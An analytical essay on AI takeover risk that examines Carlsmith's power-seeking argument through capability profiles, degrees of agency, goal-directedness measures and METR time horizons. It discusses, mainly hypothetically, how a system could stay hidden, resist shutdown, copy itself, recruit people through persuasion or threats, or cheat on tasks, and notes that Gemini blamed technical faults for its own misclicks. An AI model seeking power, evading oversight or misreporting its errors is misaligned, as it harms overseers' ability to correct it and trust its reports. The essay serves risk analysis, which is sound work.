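Economists often model work in which one bad component can ruin the rest by multiplying together the quality of each component. They call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use it in *O-Ring Automation* to study which jobs machines will take over. They argue that predictions based on the average share of tasks a machine can do will overstate how many workers it displaces, because displacement depends on where the bottlenecks are.

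The product depends on how an evaluator divides up the skills. If managing resources counts as two skills, managing money and managing people, and the system scores 0.3 at both, its product falls from 0.54 to 0.16 because the weakness counts twice, even though the system is no worse than before.

The passing score of 1.0 is also hard to reach, because it describes an imaginary person who equals the world's best hacker, persuader and manager. A real hacker might score 1.0 at hacking, 0.6 at persuasion and 0.7 at management, for a product of 0.42. The invented system would beat that person and still fail the test. However, three specialists working together could score 1.0, and they are the more relevant opponents. Carlsmith warns that outperforming the best individuals, even by a wide margin, does not imply outperforming the best human groups with the best available technology.

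Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows that rules like these belong to one mathematical family, the generalized means:

M_p = [ (1/n) × Σ q_i^p ]^(1/p)

Here n is the number of skills, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product and so falls on the same side of 1.0 as the product. The result approaches the minimum as p falls without limit and the maximum as p rises without limit. The invented system has a geometric mean of 0.81 and a harmonic mean of 0.62.

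Fourati applies this family of means to GPT-5's scores in the ten cognitive domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues. The model gets 58% with the ordinary mean (a point more than the published domain scores add up to), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. The last two are much lower mainly because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. That score would make a true geometric mean zero as well, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were ten times smaller, the 16% would become about 13%, so the exact figure isn't very informative.

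Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. He notes that 24% is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. That is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. Fourati is also asking whether a system's intelligence is general. He argues that it is not if it has severe gaps, which may be true, but a system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent. The choice of rule for Carlsmith's argument should depend on how a system could gain power.

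### When one repair changes the result

If weak skills hold back strong ones, fixing a single weakness can suddenly make a system much more capable. Mollick calls such a weakness a reverse salient, a term he borrows from the historian Thomas Hughes. Hughes found that the development of electrical systems often stalled on one technical or social problem, and that the whole system could advance once engineers solved it.

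Mollick gives the example of slide presentations. AI models could already summarise a book and decide what belonged on each slide, but they had to build the slides with code, and the results were dull. They couldn't draw the slides as pictures because image models garbled text. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model that could produce readable words and detailed layouts. Google's NotebookLM could suddenly make elaborate presentations in almost any style, although AI models had been able to do the intellectually demanding part for more than a year.

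The invented system shows the same effect. If its score for managing resources rises from 0.3 to 0.6, its product doubles to 1.08 and it passes. If its hacking score rises by the same amount, from 1.5 to 1.8, the product reaches only 0.65. Both improvements would raise the mean equally. Fourati finds a similar effect when he raises GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0% to 30% and leaves everything else unchanged. The ordinary mean rises by only 3 points, but the geometric mean, calculated from the published domain scores, jumps to about 54%.

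Gans and Goldfarb reach a related result for automation. Even when machines improve smoothly, firms adopt them in discrete steps, and sometimes it makes sense to automate several tasks only if they are automated together. What a system can do by itself can therefore change abruptly even if each of its skills improves smoothly.

A system's worst skill is therefore a poor warning sign. Coey calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator, because by the time a very uneven system matches humans at its weakest skill, it will be far ahead of them at most others. Under the product rule, the invented system passes once its resource management reaches about 0.56, well before it matches the best human at 1.0.

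Some bottlenecks, such as AI models' trouble storing new memories, are much harder to remove. Mollick notes that researchers running clinical trials have to recruit, treat and monitor real patients. A system developing a drug or a weapon in secret could ignore regulators, but it could not make human bodies respond faster. Commercial demand probably also affects which weaknesses developers fix. Companies will pay for AI that can manage resources for months, so developers have a strong reason to improve that ability. They have much less reason to make their products good at avoiding detection.

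### Getting a missing skill from elsewhere

A system may not have to fix a weakness if something else can make up for it. Coey describes a model in which either a human or an AI does each task, whichever is better at it, and the output is the product of the better scores. If a human who scores 1.0 at managing resources takes over that task from the invented system, the product rises from 0.54 to 1.8. Passing work between them would lose some output, but the loss would have to exceed 44% to bring the product below 1.0.

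This works only if the tasks can be separated. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of automation, emphasises the order of tasks and the cost of each hand-off. The work has to change hands many times if the tasks AI does well are scattered among tasks it does badly, but may change hands only once if they come one after another.

The system or its users must also know what it is bad at. In the online sales competition that Toner describes, Gemini blamed technical faults for its own misplaced clicks. A system that makes this mistake has no reason to find someone else to do the clicking.

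Adding tools is often the easiest way to fill a gap in a system's abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) recommends assessing the complete deployed system, including its memory, its tools and the credentials that let it act, because tools can do things that the model cannot. For the Cochrane reviews, GPT-4.1 lacked, among other things, a way to send emails, which is more a matter of access than skill. People can also limit access. A system with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records, however well it understands them.

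Other AI models can also fill gaps in a system's abilities, and in Carlsmith's argument their work can count towards advanced capability, while the work of human helpers does not. Human labour could still help an AI gain power, and he suggests that a system might obtain it through payment, promises, persuasion or threats.

Shevlane and colleagues note that users, crowdworkers or other AI systems can supply a missing capability. A criminal using an AI will willingly provide what it lacks, but a system acting against its developers' wishes has to find people who do not understand what they are helping with or do not mind, and any of them might report it.

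Some skills are also much harder to obtain from others. A persuasive system that was bad at hacking could recruit hackers. The invented system could steal money and hire staff, but it is bad at choosing, paying and supervising people for months. It could put a human manager in charge of everything, but that person would hold much of the power.

### Narrow skill and lasting control

A very narrow system could still do enormous harm. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon. The expert needs a model that is very good at biology, whether or not it can also plan a holiday. The article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

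In this example, however, a person supplies the motive, the laboratory and all the skills that the model lacks. Carlsmith's premises about misaligned power-seeking exclude such cases, because the harm comes from the person's aims. Transformer also accepts that loss of control over AI depends on artificial general intelligence. Its argument gives good reason to worry about people misusing narrow systems, but little reason to think that a narrow system could take power for itself.

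The case that a system needs broad capabilities is strongest when the catastrophe has to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many different places and conditions and can adapt after a disaster, so an argument for a permanent catastrophe has to explain why they would not recover. A system that released a deadly virus might kill millions of people without gaining control of anything. To keep control, it would have to respond as its opponents changed their tactics, which would require more than skill in biology.

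Even so, requiring general intelligence seems too strict. Sienicki and Sienicki note that several moderate abilities can be effective in combination, and that harm does not always require excellence at everything. An extremely jagged system might be able to stay hidden, manage resources and outmanoeuvre human opponents while being hopeless at music, cooking and most of science, and those weaknesses would not help anyone trying to stop it.

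Whether a system needs broad capabilities also depends on how it gains power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route to disempowerment in which people delegate more and more important decisions until they cannot realistically take them back. Carlsmith, too, thinks a misaligned system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. A system that already runs a country's electricity grid with the government's consent does not need the ability to hack into it.

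## What it means for agency to come in degrees

A system that runs an electricity grid may have all the access it needs to cause a disaster, but Carlsmith's argument applies to it only if it also plans. Many AI systems seem to be agents only partly, which can mean five different things:

1. The system's planning is less sophisticated. One chess program looks two moves ahead and another looks ten.
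2. Planning drives a smaller share of what the system does. A driver plans the route to the airport but brakes by reflex.
3. The system's goals do not persist. Someone resolves to go to the gym every day and stops after a week.
4. Nobody is sure whether the system plans at all. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies, but Carlsmith leaves open whether it does anything close to weighing the long-term consequences of its actions.
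5. The word "agent" has no clear application. Engineers could know everything about a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and works out a route, and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

A system's agency can increase by degrees. An engineer could give a chess program deeper plans, let planning control more of a robot's movements, or make a system keep its goals for longer. Uncertainty or disagreement about whether a system is an agent is not a degree of agency. Researchers could resolve their doubts about AlphaStar by learning more about it, and engineers could settle a dispute about a vacuum cleaner by agreeing on a definition, without changing either system.

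Treating uncertainty as a degree of agency can lead to bad estimates of risk. Suppose a full planner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a system that doesn't plan has none. An observer who thinks a system is equally likely to be either should put the risk at 5%. But a system known to plan half as far ahead as the full planner could have a risk of almost zero, if its plans are too short to achieve anything, or almost 10%, if half the distance is enough.

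Borderline cases often arise because a system has some property to a middling degree. A man who is 178 cm tall may be a borderline case of being tall, but his height is exact. We can use it to tell whether he will fit through a low door without deciding whether he counts as tall.

### Close enough to planning

Carlsmith's test for planning is whether others can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it plans. Humans often pass this test, though people dispute whether even humans really choose actions by modelling the outcomes. If a woman's colleagues know that she wants to be in New York on Friday, they can predict, without knowing anything about her brain, that she will book a flight.

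He also lists what he does not require. A system that does agentic planning need not:

- represent its objective explicitly, or maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability);
- plan in all circumstances, or in a way that observers can easily detect;
- have objectives that are simple, long-term or the same in every situation;
- be a single unit, since many parts that don't plan may together form a system that does;
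- modify itself or learn while in use;
- have any particular powers to act, since a system that only answers questions can qualify;
- plan for the outside world, since it might only plan how to divide up its own computing effort;
- have any goals between tasks.

A system can therefore be a partial agent and still meet the condition. It might plan only occasionally, or have goals that change with the situation or disappear when a task ends. It can also meet the condition when observers are unsure whether it plans, as long as it does plan.

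Carlsmith argues that following a large number of simple rules doesn't rule out planning, because all complex thought consists of simpler steps. He thinks what a system does can resemble planning a trip to different degrees and along several dimensions, including how sophisticated and flexible its models and plans are.

His standard also doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be. Someone who assumes that a system is pursuing a goal might predict its next action correctly 99% of the time or only slightly more often than chance.

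### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies a similar idea. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between three rooms. One has a charger and the other two are empty. The robot chooses the room with the charger 80% of the time and each empty room 10% of the time. An observer can calculate its MEG in four steps.

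1. Write the proposed goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. Reaching the charger is worth 1 and reaching an empty room is worth 0.
2. For every average utility the robot could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, and entropy measures its randomness. To average 0.6, the robot must choose the charger 60% of the time, and the most random way to do this is to split the other 40% equally between the empty rooms.
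3. From these policies, select the one that best predicts what the robot does. Here it is the policy that chooses the charger 80% of the time.
4. Compare its predictions with random guessing.

For a single choice among n actions, the calculation is

MEG = max over q of Σ p(a) × [log₂ q(a) − log₂(1/n)]

where p(a) is how often the robot takes action a, and q is one of the policies from the second step. The robot's score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1) + log₂(3), or about 0.66 bits. The table compares it with four other robots.

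| Robot's choices | MEG for the goal of reaching the charger |
|---|---|
| Charger every time | 1.58 |
| Charger 80%, each empty room 10% | 0.66 |
| Charger 80%, left empty room 20% | 0.66 |
| Each door equally often | 0 |
| Left empty room every time | 0.58 |

The two robots that choose the charger 80% of the time get the same score, although one of them never enters the right-hand empty room. The goal of reaching the charger doesn't explain a preference between empty rooms, and the measure uses the most random policies so that such a preference doesn't raise the score.

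The same calculation can use a "rationality parameter", β, which describes how strongly utility influences the robot's choices. The robot chooses the charger with probability e^β / (e^β + 2). It chooses at random when β is 0, and the probability that it chooses the charger approaches 1 as β grows. The robot that chooses the charger 80% of the time has a β of about 2.1.

The last robot in the table never reaches the charger but still scores 0.58, because its behaviour fits a policy of achieving the lowest possible utility. A system can therefore score highly by reliably avoiding something as well as by reliably seeking it.

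The result also depends on which goal the observer proposes. The same robot scores the full 1.58 if the proposed goal is to enter the left empty room. If observers can propose any goal, every system that behaves consistently will look goal-directed.

Habits can look like goals too. If the charger is always behind the right-hand door, a robot that always turns right gets a perfect score. Its score drops to zero if the experimenters move the charger at random and let the robot see where it is. Evaluators therefore need to vary the conditions, but they may still miss the situations that matter most.

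Finally, MEG doesn't show whether a system plans. If a thermostat's goal is to keep a room at a set temperature, it gets the highest score possible for a choice between two actions by always heating the room when it's cold and never when it's warm. But if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep turning it on and make a cold room colder.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of failure to exclude thermostats. It requires an agent to act towards an objective, represent how its actions affect outcomes, and adapt when those effects change. All three conditions are treated as matters of degree. An advanced robotic gripper, for example, can adjust its grasp if one of its fingers becomes less responsive, while a person can switch to a different strategy altogether. These conditions are closer to Carlsmith's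 idea of planning than MEG is, but they are harder to turn into one number.

### From planning to seeking power

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith divided agency into four conditions that a system must meet to make a serious attempt to take over the world.

- **Planning capability.** The system can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out.
- **Planning-driven behaviour.** Planning drives what the system does in the case at hand. A language model may be able to plan but produce a particular answer without considering what effects the answer will have.
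- **Execution coherence.** The system's later behaviour carries out the plan and does not abandon or undermine it.
- **Takeover-inclusive search.** The plans that the system considers include one for taking over.

The first three match the three degrees of agency: how good a system's plans are, how often it acts on them, and how long it keeps to them. The fourth is separate, since a system could be an excellent planner and never think of taking power.

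In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons an agent might not consider a harmful plan. The first is that the plan conflicts with the agent's values. Someone whom a friend asks to fetch a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. The second is that the agent has overlooked a plan it would willingly carry out. A sociopath who feels no guilt might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, even though he would gladly do it if he did. Carlsmith says he would be more worried about relying on the second, because safety would then depend on a very intelligent system continuing to make a mistake.

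The 2025 essay keeps the four conditions but broadens the last one from plans for taking over the world to any plan for gaining or keeping power in problematic, unintended ways. It also treats motivation separately from agency. The system must care about some outcome in the world that is far enough in the future for power to be useful. A system that faithfully carries out its plans but cares only about finishing a piece of code in the next ten minutes may not have time to hack into more computers. A system could also care about the next century but drop every plan after an hour.

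Carlsmith thought that AI agents in 2025 already met the first three conditions at least weakly, but he found it harder to tell whether they considered ways to seek power. He expects developers to strengthen all three, because a good assistant or employee has to make plans and keep to them. Developers have no such reason to want a system that considers seizing power, but he thinks systems that understand the world well and search widely for creative solutions will probably be able to do so anyway.

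### Other ways to divide up agency

Several other groups of researchers have proposed dimensions of agency. The table sorts these dimensions by the three degrees and puts any that don't fit in the last column.

| Account | Sophistication of planning | Share of behaviour driven by planning | Persistence of goals | Also included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Planning capability | Planning-driven behaviour | Execution coherence | Search that includes takeover |
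| Chan and colleagues | Long-term planning | – | – | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity | – | – | Autonomy, efficacy, generality |
| Boddy and Joseph | – | – | Goal persistence, preference rigidity | Independent operation |

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They compare two ways to review the literature on a subject. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. It has to work out how to reach the goal without detailed instructions, which Chan and colleagues call underspecification. It also acts without a person intervening at each stage, which they call directness of impact.

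Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. They don't count many factory robots as agents, even though these robots work for long periods without an operator, because the robots affect only the product they are making, inside the factory.

Directness of impact can change when the system itself does not. If an email assistant needs a person's approval for every message and its owner removes that requirement, its impact becomes more direct, but it plans no better or more often than before. The assistant has more opportunity to do harm, which matters for risk, but only its circumstances have changed.

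Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want regulators to match oversight to the kind of agent. Their autonomy scale, adapted from one that engineers use for self-driving cars, starts with a system that can act only as a person dictates. They also grade how much effect an agent has, how complex its goals are and how many domains it works in, and combine the grades into an "agentic profile" for each system. For Carlsmith's argument, though, an agent's effect and range of domains count mostly as capability rather than agency.

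Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, try to separate agency from intelligence. They object that most tests of AI agents measure task completion, which depends on both. An agent that fails a long task might lack the skill or might have lost track of the goal. Their dimensions of agency are how rigidly a system keeps its preferences from one task to the next, how far it proceeds without asking for help, and how well it pursues a goal when its first approach fails.

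Boddy and Joseph propose to measure these dimensions of agency with probes, simple statistical tools that detect patterns in a language model's internal activity. A second set of probes would shift that activity to raise or lower each dimension. Other researchers have used this method to detect and change a model's internal representation of a user's age or education, but Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that it works for agency. If it did, it could reduce uncertainty about whether a system is pursuing a goal, because evaluators would no longer have to rely only on the system's behaviour.

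Of the four accounts in the table, only Carlsmith's has a separate entry for the extent to which planning drives a system's behaviour. Chan and colleagues' goal-directedness comes close, but they define it as acting *as if* designed to achieve an objective, which a thermostat does without planning.

Even the companies that sell agents define them differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI emphasises completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasises a model's control over its own process and use of tools. Their survey adds temporal coherence, or consistency of memory, context and intent over time, to the dimensions that researchers should test.

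### Four systems compared

A thermostat, AlphaGo, a language model that writes a business plan and a modern coding agent show that a system can have much of one kind of agency and little of another.

| | Thermostat | AlphaGo | Plan-writing model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophistication of planning | None | High, but only in Go | Unclear from the text it writes | High on some tasks |
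| Share of behaviour driven by planning | None | Almost every move | Perhaps none | Probably large |
| Persistence of goals | Fixed setting | One game | One answer | Hours, but unreliably |

Persistence alone is poor evidence of agency. A thermostat keeps its setting for years, but Miehling and colleagues grade it as purely reactive, with no model of outcomes and no ability to adapt.

AlphaGo searches through possible continuations of the game and chooses moves likely to lead to a win. Its goal lasts for only one game, but Carlsmith doesn't require goals to outlast a task. During a game, AlphaGo plans more consistently than most people.

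The model that writes a business plan is harder to judge. Writing a plan for someone else is not enough to count as agentic planning, but Carlsmith thinks that a language model might do something like agentic planning while generating text, and that its output need not reveal whether it does. Planning therefore drives little of the model's behaviour, and possibly none. MEG would not resolve this uncertainty, because the model might score highly for the goal of writing text that looks like a good plan, and an evaluator who had seen only the text could not tell whether it also had the goal of making the business succeed.

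A coding agent can observe the effects of its actions and correct its predictions when they are wrong. It runs a program, reads the error message and changes the code. In one of Zeng and colleagues' software projects, an agent noticed and reversed its own faulty upgrade, which a thermostat could not do. Astra's 29-hour effort to break into a browser suggests that its planning can be sophisticated and persistent, although its low completion rate on long software projects raises doubts about how reliably it keeps to a task.

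It is less clear how much of a coding agent's behaviour comes from planning. An agent may write a list of steps and then follow it, but it might have taken the same steps without planning, because programmers in its training data usually take them. Evaluators could test this by changing the situation so that the usual steps no longer work, just as they could move the robot's charger.

### Degrees of strategic awareness

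Strategic awareness also comes in degrees, as Carlsmith acknowledges. A system can know a lot about the effects of gaining power but use little of that knowledge to plan. For example, the plan-writing model may be able to explain in detail how a system might avoid being shut down, but not use that knowledge to choose its own actions.

A coding agent might use a little of what it knows when it plans, such as that more memory would let it finish sooner, and so include a request for more. A more strategically aware agent would also consider that its operators could stop it, how they would react if it resisted, and whether it could copy itself to another computer first. Each step requires a broader model of the world, and Carlsmith doesn't specify exactly how broad it must be.

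Simple forms of power-seeking may need hardly any strategic awareness. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders got rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team got a reward for touching the objects, but the hiders still learned to block the entrances to their room. When the seekers used a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in place.

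The players had learned to control resources that their opponents needed, without knowing anything about the world outside the game. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning they did. The experiment shows that training can produce power-seeking in a small world, but the hiders could not have planned to stop OpenAI from ending the experiment, because nothing in their world represented OpenAI.

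### When planning makes power useful

For a system that plans, power is a means to an end, but seeing its value takes some foresight. Suppose a system can do one job a day, or spend a day acquiring a second computer that will double its output from then on. Over n days, it completes n jobs if it never acquires the computer and 2(n − 1) jobs if it acquires it on the first day, so the computer is worth acquiring only if n is more than 2. Over ten days, it raises the total from 10 jobs to 18.

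A system that looks only a day or two ahead will therefore see no reason to acquire the computer, and neither will a brilliant planner that doesn't care how many jobs it completes after tomorrow. Sophisticated planning and concern for later outcomes both strengthen the reason to seek power, but neither is enough by itself.

The overall share of a system's behaviour driven by planning can mislead, because Carlsmith's condition in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* is that planning must drive behaviour *in the specific case*. A system that acts out of habit 99% of the time could be dangerous if it plans whenever it has a chance to gain power. Another could plan almost everything it does but handle requests for passwords by a fixed rule that no plan can override. An average over all behaviour would make the first system look safer than the second.

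Several of the other dimensions matter less here. A system doesn't need complex goals, because extra computing power can help with a simple one. It also doesn't need to set its own goals. Miehling and colleagues' definition covers systems that choose only how to pursue a goal someone else gave them, and such a system could still choose to do so by gaining power. Rigid preferences could matter more, since a system that won't give up its preferences has a reason to stop people from changing them.

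Carlsmith accepts that a strategically aware planner might not seek power. He imagines a system that should supply electricity to two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, plans to supply only one. It could do this without considering plans to gain power. He thinks this would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to understand that power would help and consistently leave it out of its plans.

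He predicts that a system planning towards a flawed objective will by default seek power if power would help and the system can recognise this. He tried to define planning and strategic awareness strongly enough to support this prediction, but he concedes that sufficiently loose versions of the concepts may not. There may be no reason to expect power-seeking from an agent that only barely meets the definition, with short plans and a narrow model of the world.

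Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning. It concerns a system that reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complex situations. If that pattern extends to a new situation in which power would help bring about the outcome, the system should seek power there too. But the pattern may not extend. The robot that always turned right reached its charger reliably until someone moved it. Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger if the system plans, because planning would explain why its success should carry over to new situations.

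Persistence affects both the value of power and the chance of getting it. Money is less useful to an agent that will forget by tomorrow what it wanted the money for, and a plan that takes months will fail if the agent drops it after a day. But some kinds of power take very little persistence to acquire. Carlsmith observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, even though they will never devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company.

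## Intermittent agency and plans that take a long time

Permanently disempowering humanity would take sustained effort, because a system would have to gain power and then keep it while people tried to take it back. Intermittent agency seems to make this difficult, because a system that plans in some episodes and not in others will sooner or later stop working on its plan.

How much protection intermittent agency gives depends on whether the system merely pauses its plan between episodes or sometimes acts against it. If planning drives a system's behaviour on one day in five, a plan that needs 100 days of work will take 500 days, as long as the work survives the days in between. But if there is a 1% chance on each of the other 400 days that the system undoes the work or reports it to its operators, the plan has less than a 2% chance of surviving.

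People plan intermittently too. A novelist who writes for an hour each morning can finish a book because the manuscript is still there the next day.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, proposed a way to measure progress on long tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models, explains the procedure:

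1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the rest.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

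On METR's current tasks, the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The GPT-5 figure predates a March 2026 correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

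A project that would take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours, is 125 times as long as a 16-hour task, a difference of about seven doublings. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate seven doublings would take about four years. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, which would shorten the wait to about 20 months. Either trend could change before then.

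A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do, so Astra's 29 hours of work on a browser don't show that it has a 29-hour horizon. Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one either. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, a plan to get rich through thousands of unconnected small thefts would be a short task, even if it went on for years.

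The figures also come from METR tasks that are unusually self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so we can infer little from a 16-hour horizon in software about how long a political campaign the same model could run.

### A constant chance of failure

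To say anything about plans that take months, we need to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task then has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task, because it has to get through one hour and then another. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length T is

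P(T) = 2^(−T/h)

The same formula describes radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. It suggests that current systems have very little chance of completing long plans. Four weeks of full-time work is 160 hours, or ten half-lives for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, so the agent would have about a 0.1% chance of completing it.

The model also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting P(T) to 0.8 gives

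T = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

Opus 4.5 was thus much less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts. Its success also seems to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR's own curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as

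P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^k)

where k controls how steeply success falls. The curve passes through both of Opus 4.5's horizons if k is about 0.58. For a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, or about 48 hours, this curve gives a 21% chance of success and the constant-failure model gives 0.1%. Neither figure deserves much trust so far from the measurements, but they differ by a factor of about 200 on the long tasks that matter most for Carlsmith's argument.

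Tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for a model, which could explain the gap between 93 minutes and 27 minutes. For example, a model could fail at a constant rate on each task but have a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%.

| Task length | Success on the 60% it finds easier | Success on the 40% it finds harder | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
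| 28 minutes | 98% | 52% | 80% |
| 4 hours 46 minutes | 83% | 0.1% | 50% |

The imaginary model follows Ord's formula exactly on each kind of task, yet its two horizons are almost the same as those of Opus 4.5. Most of the imaginary model's failures on short tasks come from the kind of work it is bad at.

Results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success in each run, it would succeed in all six on only one task in 64, and fail in all six on the same proportion. Another explanation for the gap is that fatal mistakes cluster near the beginning of a task, for example because the agent misreads its instructions. That would also make short tasks riskier than Ord's model predicts,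 but it would not explain why GPT-5 succeeded every time on some tasks and failed every time on others.

Jaggedness and unreliability over long tasks overlap, so lowering an estimate of danger separately for each may count some failures twice.

The kind of work in a plan can also matter more than the plan's length. The imaginary model has a 68% chance of completing a ten-hour plan if all the work is of the kind that is easier for it, but only an 18% chance if one of the ten hours is work that is harder for it.

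### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A system that fails at a long task might have pursued the wrong goal throughout, or it might have pursued no goal for long. Carlsmith's argument needs systems of the former kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the difference by giving a model the same problem at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

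error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For software tasks, each run scores 1 for each automated test the code passes and 0 for each test it fails. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average error on that test is 1 − p, which consists of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Two models can both pass 80% of ten tests on average but differ in incoherence. One passes the same eight tests every time, so it has no variance and an incoherence of zero. The other passes each test in 80% of its runs, so its error of 0.2 consists of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, an incoherence of 80%.

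Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder problems take longer, which could explain the pattern by itself, so the researchers also compared runs on the same problem. Runs longer than the median were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

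Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The models seem to have learned the target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

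Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, Carlsmith's scenario is less worrying, but the measurements only partly support their view.

Consistent error usually indicates inability rather than a secret goal, as when a student gets the same algebra problem wrong every time. By the same calculation, variance makes up at most about 17% of GPT-5's error on the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, because most of its failures came on tasks it failed every time. It would be a mistake to infer that the rest was misalignment.

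Large variation in results between runs can also hide a constant aim. For example, an agent might ignore its assigned task in every run and look for a way to cheat, but find a different one each time. Comparing outcomes across runs therefore doesn't directly measure execution coherence, which concerns what happens within a single run.

The researchers qualify their own findings, because they believe the training objectives behind their tasks were reasonably well specified. They worry that if developers train a model towards a flawed objective, the resulting bias will dominate as the model becomes more capable, because it will follow that objective more faithfully.

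### Retries, error recovery, notes and copies

A reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each exam question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size. They point out that this rarely works for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't return to its starting point and try again, for example after sending an email.

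Retrying one stage at a time is more practical. If the 160-hour plan is divided into ten 16-hour stages, each with a 50% chance of success, an agent that goes straight through has about a 0.1% chance of completing all ten. An agent that can check each stage and repeat it until it succeeds will almost certainly finish. It needs two attempts per stage on average, or about 320 hours of work instead of 160.

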